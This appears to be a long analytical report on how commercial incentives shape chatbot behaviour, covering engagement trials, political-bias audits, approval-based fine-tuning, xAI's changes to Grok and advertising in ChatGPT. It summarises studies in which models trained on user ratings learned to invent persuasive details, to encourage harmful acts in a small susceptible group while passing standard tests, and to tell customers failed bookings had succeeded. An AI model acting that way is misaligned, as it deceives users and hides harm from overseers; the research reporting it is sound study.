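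Researchers asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant one of three formats: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an "engaging" voice, which a system prompt made more expressive and responsive. They let some people talk about whatever they liked and assigned others personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

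People spent more time with the version the researchers designed to be engaging. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Speech may take longer than typing, so the 11% difference between the two voices is a better measure of the engaging manner's effect. According to an automated classifier, the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries, for example by missing signs of discomfort, in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text.

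The engaging voice did not leave people worse off on average. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those given either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those given text, though the difference was smaller among those who talked longest. But the voice affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice, while someone who spent that long with the text version may have been unusually keen on chatbots. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares different kinds of people, which random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

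Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain either change. People who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier, have less contact with others, and show more emotional dependence and compulsive use. But the researchers did not assign anyone to talk for longer, so the trial is better evidence that design changes how long people stay than that staying longer harms them.

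The paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI released HH. OpenAI's researchers had therefore already linked heavy use to dependence when the company judged HH partly by how many people came back each day.

### Political answers

People don't seem to want a chatbot that takes their side on everything. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, respondents from both parties thought nearly all the answers leaned left. When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model.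 This last increase was modest and came from Republicans.

Hall reported a later run, from the late summer of 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats and Republicans each thought better of answers slanted toward their own party than other respondents did, but both groups, like independents, gave the highest marks for quality to answers that seemed unslanted. Respondents judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning model, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to make it politically neutral.

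The marks for quality may partly reflect a reader's reluctance to call an answer slanted when she likes it. The instruction to be neutral is stronger evidence, because there the researchers changed the answers themselves. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.)

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Respondents in the political studies read answers to plain questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The model was not told their views, so it could not echo them, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants had told the chatbot their own side of a quarrel. Hall left leading questions and personalised answers for future work, so his studies did not test what happens when a voter states her view and the chatbot praises it.

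Developers also have different commercial incentives on public and private questions. A company that sells one model to Democrats and Republicans annoys some customers whenever the model takes a side, so it has a commercial reason to prefer neutral answers. A chatbot that takes a user's side against her sister annoys no one in the conversation. Commercial pressure could therefore push the same developer towards fairness on public questions and flattery on private ones.

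Even a preference for neutrality can produce bad answers if developers pursue it too far. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the chatbot replied that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly corrected this. Nobody has shown that user ratings caused the answer, but training that rewards sounding balanced would favour it.

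### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what models learn when they are trained to win an audience's approval. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 8 billion parameters each and are small compared with commercial chatbots.

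The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou used 1,024 source texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each text, a model produced two messages, along with the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 invented people, each with a personality, who commented on the two messages and chose one.

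El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most of the audience chose and discards the other. Its *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_y | a)]

Here a is the source text, m_y is the winning message with its reasoning, π is the probability the model gives that message, and E is the average over all examples. If training raises the probability of a winning message from 0.1 to 0.2, its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. Training thus makes the model more likely to write the kind of message that won.

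The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Each tᵢ is one audience member's comment on the two messages, and the sum runs over all 20 members. The weight λ, which El and Zou set to 1, determines how much the comments count. Buyers' choices show only which pitch won, but in their comments they might explain that they found the other one vague.

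The models had instructions to stay truthful, but neither formula includes a term for truth, so nothing in training rewarded them for it. After training, El and Zou used GPT-4o to flag problems in the messages each model wrote for the test texts, and people checked the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgements.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
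|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

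In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common after training. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts out of 1,024 to 49, a relative rise of 189%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, from about 80 posts to 57. The two models' rates were therefore closer after training than before, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the audience was pushing both models towards one style of post.

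Large relative increases here can reflect small counts. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from roughly 9 pitches to 15.

The abstract pairs these increases with gains in popularity, but two of its three pairs mix results from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. Both social media figures come from Qwen with text feedback.

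In some of the results, misconduct and success did not rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only 50.1% of contests against its untrained version, almost no gain. Llama's posts won more often than before while spreading less disinformation. Training on approval often increased misconduct, but neither model had to mislead to win.

The paper's examples suggest that the models learned to supply specific details and invented some when the source had none. The untrained versions of Llama and Qwen tended to be vague, and audiences probably like detail. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Such inventions are classed as deception in the table,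 but they could happen without anything resembling a strategy to deceive.

El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. On Arena's scale, this would be a lead of about 43 points, more than the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026. The result supports using the simulated audience as a stand-in for buyers' tastes on this task. It doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, since only about 1 in 40 was misleading.

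The experiment also involves less competition than its title suggests, because the two messages compared in training came from the same model. A company with no rivals could run the same training and get the same behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from approval, but not whether competition forces a company to teach it that. The baseline was the model before this training. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a stricter comparison, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training whichever messages are rewarded.

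### Singling out susceptible users

Training on approval ratings can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings those users might give. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, which suits thumbs ratings because it learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same question.

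The researchers built four settings in which they expected problems. A chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. A political chatbot learned to agree strongly with extreme views. An adviser learned to leave out the risks when users were considering something harmful. A booking assistant, whose booking tool always failed, learned to tell customers that their booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

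These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had received safety training. Because the researchers wrote the settings so that bad conduct would earn good ratings, the results give little evidence of how often real users reward such conduct. Williams and colleagues call the adviser setting unrealistic, because its users always enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot well.

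Their most important experiment relaxed this assumption. In the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise this 2% from details in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else proper advice. In the main version, the background hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

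An invented example shows why training can find such a small group. Suppose a user's rating is 0.9 when she likes the kind of answer she gets and 0.1 when she doesn't. Giving everyone proper advice earns an average of 0.884, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.116. Giving proper advice to the 98% who prefer it and encouragement to the other 2% earns 0.9. That is only 0.016 more than proper advice for everyone, but training keeps adjusting the model as long as some change raises the score. An A/B test would record a slight improvement in satisfaction, and staff who read a few dozen ordinary conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

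Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. This resembles Adler's worry that training against flattery could leave a model that flatters only when nobody will notice.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. The researchers added examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful conduct, even though it sometimes improved the model's test scores. They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful, which often helped. However, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and began discouraging people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had the model reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

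The models in this experiment are old, and developers' safeguards have changed since 2024. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. They expected stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their experiment had no real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would have been unethical.

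### From experiments to a company's reward

Both training experiments support a causal claim, because the researchers changed the reward, then watched the behaviour change. They don't show how much weight a company gives to approval. In El and Zou's work, the audience's choice alone decided which messages the model learned from, whereas OpenAI combines users' ratings with other signals and has published none of the weights. Williams and colleagues came closer to a company's situation when they tried to dilute the ratings with safety data, and their results show that other training examples don't necessarily cancel the effect.

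The best evidence about a realistic mixture of training signals is still Meta's trial with predicted hearts, which had real users and published weights. Helpfulness fell more as the weight on hearts increased, and Meta's researchers saw this and preferred the smaller weight. A company that measures the harm from training on approval can therefore limit it, at least when the harm appears in an average. Meta's figures would not show whether a small group of users was getting much worse answers than the rest.

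*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tests whether a commercial setting changes the conduct of 12 frontier models that the researchers did not train for competitive success. It compares each model trading among competitors with the same model operating alone, so differences between models can't explain the result. Because the developers had already trained these models, the design isolates the effect of the setting and can't show which rewards the developers had used.

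Reinforcement learning can also make a model behave better in a market. *Agent Bazaar*, published in May 2026, simulated a year in which five firms run by language models sold the same product to 50 customers. Customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. Each firm started with 500 units of money and paid 2 a day in running costs, so a firm that sold at cost would go bankrupt after 250 days, and a price war could ruin all five. The models failed to restrain themselves. Extra instructions and tools helped, but not enough under harder conditions. Agents trained with reinforcement learning to behave stably did better than the leading models.

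Every model faced the same market rules, yet some were more prone to price wars than others, so their behaviour depended on how developers had trained them as well as on the competition. But the researchers could choose stability as the goal because they had nothing to lose by it, whereas a company would have to expect some return. Stability also favours the five firms, which stay in business when prices stay above cost, while customers might prefer a price war for as long as it lasted.

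## Grok and its owner's instructions

In most of the cases so far, a company trained its chatbot towards what users seemed to like. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has also changed its chatbot, Grok, because Musk disliked its answers. He describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and as an alternative to his rivals' "woke" chatbots. If one owner can decide how a popular chatbot talks about politics, at least that developer still has considerable control despite competition.

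### From February to July 2025

Training alone did not give Grok the politics Musk wanted. In February 2025 he promised that the new Grok 3 would be more "based", slang for speaking one's mind regardless of what others think. According to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025), it answered controversial questions much as its predecessor and its rivals did, though it was sometimes more likely to present both sides. Grok also generated claims that Musk spread lies, and that he and Donald Trump both deserved the death penalty. xAI patched the death penalty answers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

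A few days later, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line once people pointed it out.

In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk was promoting at the time. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

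If xAI's accounts are right, a single employee could change Grok's answers for every user, and this happened twice in three months. Both changes suited Musk's opinions, but that is weak evidence that he ordered them, since an employee hoping to please him might have made them on their own.

Musk's part in the later changes is clearer because he announced them. In June, Grok told a user of X, Musk's social network, that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X's users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

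xAI rewrote the prompt over the holiday weekend of 4 July. An update two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The new prompt told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

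On 8 July, Grok wrote a series of antisemitic posts on X. It recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time, apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He may be partly right, since a troll account had provoked the first posts. But xAI's control was also cruder than he had implied, because its one-sentence instruction could push Grok in a direction without limiting how far it would go.

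Grok 4 came out the next day. Users soon noticed that on some subjects it looked up what Musk had said before answering, as heise reported in *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. A model could do this without any instruction if it had learned who owned the company and treated his views as the company's. Musk's opinions would then have affected the answers without anyone at xAI deciding that they should.

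### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Using the old prompts recreated Grok's older behaviour, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Because the questions stayed the same, the prompts are the most likely reason the answers changed.

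When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents under the July prompt. On 8 July, its answer on the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, its answer was two, and it described the earlier idea as "subjective fluff".

Another answer changed soon after Musk complained about it. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Its new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

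By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes.

Musk presumably didn't want the leftward changes. An instruction to be politically incorrect describes an attitude, and the model has to infer from its training what that attitude implies for each subject. xAI's staff also overcorrected in their first update after the antisemitic posts, which moved Grok's answers sharply to the left. They reversed this within days, and on 15 July they brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

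xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. In the summer of 2025, then, most of Grok's slant came from the prompt. This may explain why the respondents in *AI's Political Architecture* judged Grok the most left-leaning model, if they were reading answers from the version without the prompt.

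The test is good evidence of control, because xAI changed the politics of a public chatbot's answers within days and without retraining it. The control was shallow, though. If the prompt caused most of the change, removing it would have left a model much like its rivals, which would mean that developers' trained models had stayed similar even though their owners held different opinions.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

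By 2026 the difference may have gone deeper. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the political scientist Timoneda tested six companies' models in 7,500 scripted conversations. In each one, a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the identity.

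Two language models classified whether each reply took a position and scored positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed in 94% of their classifications. Timoneda counted a neutral summary of both sides as a refusal because it doesn't take a position.

Grok 4.3 refused in 85% of its replies about abortion. When it took a position, it moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberal users middling answers. It was the only model whose answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion, even though the user had not previously mentioned guns. On climate change, where 10 meant the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 with a user who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with a strong sceptic. It condemned Nazism to all users, including Nazi sympathisers.

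Timoneda had given Grok 3 the same script in February, five months before the main study, so the two releases can be compared.

| User's identity | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the question |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.83 |
| Everyone, with refusals scored as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

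Grok 3 agreed with whoever was asking. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, especially strong ones, but no longer with liberals. Its answers to moderate conservatives were less restrictive than before, so the change was not a simple move to the right. The average barely changed, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed these changes.

The two releases also differed in which users they gave a position to. Grok 3 gave one in at most 8% of replies until the user pressed a second time, and then mainly to liberals. By that point in the conversation, Grok 4.3 was giving a position to 62% of moderate conservatives.

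Timoneda says the comparison shows a change in behaviour but not its cause. xAI might have intended the change, or it might be a side effect of training for something else. The direction of the change fits Musk's public statements, but the Times test had already found many answers moving against his wishes, so direction alone is weak evidence of intent. The comparison also covers only one topic and uses a single judge, and nobody can repeat it because Grok 3 is no longer available.

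### Advice on the midterm elections

Two weeks before the American elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each model three times per race through the models' APIs, with web search on, and told them to give one name and not hedge. Taiwan's yam News calculated the totals from Convovo's published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026).

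| Answers out of 1,437 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate and in 66% of all its answers. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% and 75%, respectively. Neither model was simply predicting the winner, since Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

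The web sources Grok used explain much of its result. Bot Mutiny's *Study: Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time* (2026) reports that Grok's searches turned up X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. GPT also tended to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok tended to search for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

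Parikh then reran 30 races without search, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. When Parikh ran all 479 races the same way, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from its trained weights and Grok's from its searches.

That is probably right, but this version of the test both removed the search and added the candidates' names and parties. The party labels alone might make a model more cautious. Developers also influence search, because they decide which sources the search tool covers and their training affects the model's queries. Musk owns X, so a search that often returns posts from X gives his network influence over Grok's answers even if xAI never intended a political result.

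Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not see. Parikh suspected hidden instructions, though the tokens could equally be harmless directions for using the search tool. Either way, outsiders can no longer assume that Grok's API gives them the model without xAI's instructions.

GPT's result is harder to reconcile with the view that developers control what they build. OpenAI tells its models not to have a political agenda, yet GPT-6.1 Sol was more one-sided than Grok, whose owner spent more than $445 million supporting Republicans in the same elections. OpenAI replied that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. When asked the same question, ChatGPT and Grok's own app both declined to recommend a candidate. OpenAI's point is fair for most users, but the difference also suggests that OpenAI has more control over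 whether its chatbot answers than over which way the underlying model leans.

Grok's writing also does not simply follow Musk's electoral interests. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats, because Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia gave no extra favour to Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group had spent money. An owner trying to help his candidates would probably have produced a different pattern.

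### How models treat their makers' scandals

An owner's interests might also appear in how a chatbot treats its own company. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven companies were asked to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models then rated how favourable each response was.

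Some models are kinder than others, and some stories are worse than others, so a simple average would be misleading. Finke and Casper therefore fitted a formula that accounts for both:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ·χ + error

Here χ is ½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ otherwise, and θ measures *partiality*. As an invented example, suppose Grok gives stories about xAI a rating of 0.55 and stories about other companies 0.50, while its rivals' models give them 0.40 and 0.50. Grok and its rivals rate other companies the same, but Grok is 0.15 gentler about xAI, so θ is 0.15. The highest possible value, 1, would mean complete praise for the model's maker and complete condemnation of everyone else.

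| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's figure is four times OpenAI's and equals about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale. One of the stories was about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When a prompt asked how to change one's dealings with xAI in the light of it, Grok 4.3 advised no change and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk" that the company had fixed.

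Finke and Casper offer three possible causes. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation. It might do so by accident, for example by training on documents in which employees write warmly about their employer. Or a model might develop the tendency on its own, once it has learned who made it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

All seven companies would profit from a chatbot that played down their scandals, yet three companies' models show no sign of doing so, which counts against a simple commercial explanation. The effect was weakest in the newest models at all four companies where it appeared. It may be fading, or newer models may more often detect that they are being tested.

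A 2026 study by Buyl and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence* found a broader pattern. Finke and Casper summarise it as an overlap between the ideology a model expresses and that of its creators, which partly explains why models differ in their politics. The overlap could reflect deliberate choices, but it could also arise if the creators trained on text from their own country and employed raters who shared their assumptions.

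### "User active seconds"

Musk also wanted more people to use Grok. After leaving his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, where he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. Two people with knowledge of the meetings described the measure to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Chai rewarded something similar in 2023, and OpenAI says it avoids measures of this kind.

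Weeks after his return, xAI released Ani, a sexualised anime-style companion. Its instructions, which the reporters obtained from the website's source code, told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions told it to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled.

These instructions are direct evidence that xAI wanted its companions to hold people's attention, but they don't show that every tactic worked. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, possessive replies to a goodbye put people off the app. If that holds for Ani's users, whoever wrote the jealous character was relying on a hunch about what lonely people like, or on a fashion in fiction, rather than on retention figures.

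xAI also loosened its limits on sexual material in training. It had at first told several teams to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule. The staff who labelled Grok's outputs had to sign a waiver accepting that they would see disturbing content.

In December, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women. Many were made by altering photographs of real people without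 their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images over a slightly longer period appeared to depict children, extrapolating from 101 found in a sample of 20,000.

Usage rose at the same time. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The app also rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten on Apple's list of free apps. X's head of product said that four days in early January had brought the network's highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images.

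Downloads don't show how many people kept using Grok or paid for it, and some may have downloaded it out of curiosity about the scandal or to try a new model that Musk was advertising. A manager who watched only usage would still find it hard to see January as a failure.

On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Critics saw this as charging for the abuse. A week later, X barred everyone from using Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothes, but the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

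### A niche or an escape

Musk's political instructions can look independent of market pressure. He promised changes after reading individual answers on X, and no sales figure seems to have prompted them. The slant didn't bring Grok a mass audience for most of 2025 either, since the app stayed far behind ChatGPT until the scandal over images, yet Musk kept asking for it. An owner who cared only about popularity would have had little reason to keep political incorrectness in the July prompt after the antisemitic posts.

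But the slant was also a selling point. Fox News reported that when xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20, Musk and others on X advertised its "non woke" answers beside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Some customers probably wanted this, since Republicans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall became somewhat more willing to use a model once its answers seemed neutral.

The federal government became another possible customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". Months earlier, Meta had boasted that Llama 4's political tilt was "comparable to Grok", according to an opinion piece in The New Republic. If competitors treat Grok's slant as a selling point, Grok may now keep it for commercial reasons as well as because of its owner's convictions.

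xAI's version for businesses fits the niche explanation too. The users of X, many of whom share Musk's politics, got the slanted Grok, while companies that might not want a political chatbot got one that answered much like its rivals. A firm that was trying only to maximise revenue could easily have made the same division.

Musk seems to have had discretion over Grok's politics within a range that some customers would accept, which fits the view that the market limits developers' choices. The same market included chatbots with clearly different political behaviour, which counts against the stronger view that the market determines those choices. On engagement, however, Musk chose to adopt a usage target although he had less need to please users than almost any competitor. An owner free of commercial pressure may therefore still want growth.

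The other companies' restraint may have made Musk's choices more profitable. Most large developers refused to produce sexual images of real people, so a company that allowed them would attract the users who wanted them. A company can gain more from breaking a rule when all its competitors follow it than when none do. OpenAI promised erotic conversations for adults some months after xAI released Ani, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was copying xAI.

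### What the other companies provided

Grok also had help from its owner that an independent start-up would lack, which eased the market pressure on it. xAI owns X, which gave the chatbot an audience, posts to learn from and a place where Musk could advertise it to his followers. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI.

How free Musk was from market pressure depends on how much of Grok's cost these businesses covered. If Grok's revenue could cover its costs, its politics appealed to a niche of customers that happened to suit him, but if it would have run out of money without the other businesses, he was paying to offer an unpopular product. Character.AI, which had no such support, went bankrupt partly because it could not cover its costs.

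xAI could just as well have spent the money on caution. For most of 2025, its safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Competition can't easily explain the difference, because those rivals faced it too and most had no owner like Musk to fall back on.

Control over Grok also belonged to very few people. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children and celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. Three of the senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, the month X opened the tools to everyone.

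## Advertising, subscriptions and business customers

Musk could pay for Grok out of his other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such owner, so they depend on investors and on what they can sell. In early 2026, OpenAI put advertisements into ChatGPT, while Anthropic promised to keep them out of its chatbot, Claude. If a developer's source of income affects which model behaviour is profitable, then choosing its customers is one way to control how its models behave.

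### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reports that Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on adult Americans who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads. Labelled ads would appear below answers when a sponsor's product or service was relevant to the conversation, but not near topics such as health or politics.

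The announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), contained five principles. OpenAI said that ads would support its mission, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could switch off personalisation or pay to avoid ads. The other two principles, which concern the model's behaviour, are that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent. The last principle does not cover whether users return each day, which OpenAI tracks, and each return is another chance to show an ad.

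The first advertisers on ChatGPT each had to commit at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system for smaller businesses. By 31 August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries, at an annualised rate of $1 billion, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the safer guide to a year's sales, because annualising sales from a shopping holiday exaggerates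 the total.

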